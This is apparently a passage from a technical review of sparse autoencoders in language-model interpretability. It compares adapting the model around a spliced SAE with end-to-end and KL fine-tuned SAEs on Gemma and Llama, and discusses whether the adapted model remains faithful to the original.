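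Adaptation was also much faster than end-to-end training. In Gemma 2 2B (original loss 2.476), an ordinary SAE plus adaptation reached a loss of 2.57 after 12 hours, while an end-to-end SAE took 243 hours. In Llama 3.2 1B, adaptation was 2 to 10 times as fast, but the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to end-to-end training, because the researchers did not tune its learning rate and trained the end-to-end SAEs on KL divergence alone. Karvonen's short fine-tune, which changes only the SAE, did slightly better than adapting the whole model and much better than adapting only the layers after the SAE.

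Adaptation helped most when the model contained several SAEs at once. In Llama-3.1-8B, it reduced the loss from 7.83 to 2.78 with seven SAEs and from 11.00 to 5.78 with fifteen.

Benchmark scores improved less than loss. The last column gives the scores of the adapted model without an SAE:

| Test and model | SAE | SAE, adapted | Original | Adapted, no SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, Gemma 2 2B | 44.2 | 45.8 | 49.3 | 50.0 |
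| MMLU, Gemma 2 9B | 64.2 | 65.7 | 70.0 | 68.8 |
| MMLU, Gemma 2 27B | 70.9 | 71.3 | 72.1 | 72.7 |
| HellaSwag, Gemma 2 2B | 50.9 | 52.1 | 55.0 | 56.0 |
| HellaSwag, Gemma 2 9B | 58.3 | 59.6 | 61.2 | 61.9 |
| HellaSwag, Gemma 2 27B | 61.0 | 62.7 | 65.3 | 65.5 |

Adaptation recovered 26–45% of the points lost to splicing. The smallest gain, 0.4 points for the 27B model on MMLU, is within the margin of error. The adapted Gemma 2 2B did better on several SAEBench tests. For example, its best score for removing misleading attributes rose from 0.448 to 0.526. Descriptions of the latents were about as accurate as before. Steering with four chosen latents also improved, but by less than one point out of 100 for three of them.

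### Why the gains do not add up

Karvonen tried combining a KL fine-tune of the SAE with other methods, such as adapting the model, and found that a second method added very little to the first. Small linear or MLP corrections after the SAE achieved about 60% of the fine-tune's gain on their own, but added almost nothing on top of it.

Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on squared error share a source of error that is easy to correct. Other results fit this explanation. A rank-2 correction to the SAE itself captured more than half of the fine-tune's benefit. Chen and colleagues found that adapting only the first layer after the SAE achieved 88% of the improvement from adapting all the later layers. Such small corrections would probably not achieve this much if the methods mainly restored thousands of missing features.

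The rest of the damage is harder to remove. After Karvonen's fine-tune, between half and four fifths of the original rise in loss remained. These combinations of methods did not include the bypass, so adding it might bring further gains in models with massive activations.

### Is the adapted model still the one to explain?

Interpretability researchers usually want to understand a particular model, and adaptation changes that model's weights. Chen and colleagues accept that this rules the method out for some purposes. They argue that inserting an SAE already alters the model, and that adaptation brings its predictions closer to the original's. They also compared activations in the later layers on 500,000 tokens and found them slightly closer to the original model's after adaptation, so adaptation did not lower the loss by moving those activations further from the original's.

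This only partly answers the objection, because the average change in distance was small and an adapted model can come closer to the original by predicting what the SAE has lost. Suppose an SAE keeps the concept "hospital" but loses "ward". If most hospital texts mention wards, the adapted layers can learn to add some "ward" whenever they receive "hospital". This lowers the average KL divergence, but on a text about a hospital's finances, the later layers receive a "ward" concept that was not there originally. Setting the hospital latent to zero would then remove both concepts, so the latent would look more important than it is in the original model.

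No one has shown that the adapted Gemma and Llama models do this, but some results are compatible with it. The loss improved on average but worsened on 37% of tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues found that transcoders trained together had learned to compensate for one another's errors, and the same could happen in many places when a model is adapted around seven or fifteen SAEs. An SAE fine-tuned on KL divergence could also learn to guess, by mixing some "ward" into the decoder direction of its hospital latent, but this would leave the language model's own weights unchanged.

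The objection matters less if developers intend to release the adapted model with its SAE in place. They would then be explaining the model that people use, but would have to accept its lower benchmark scores. Because adaptation leaves the SAE unchanged, researchers studying the original model can edit the same latent in both models, keeping the error term in the original, and check whether the effects match. Chen and colleagues leave open whether their method leads to more faithful circuits.
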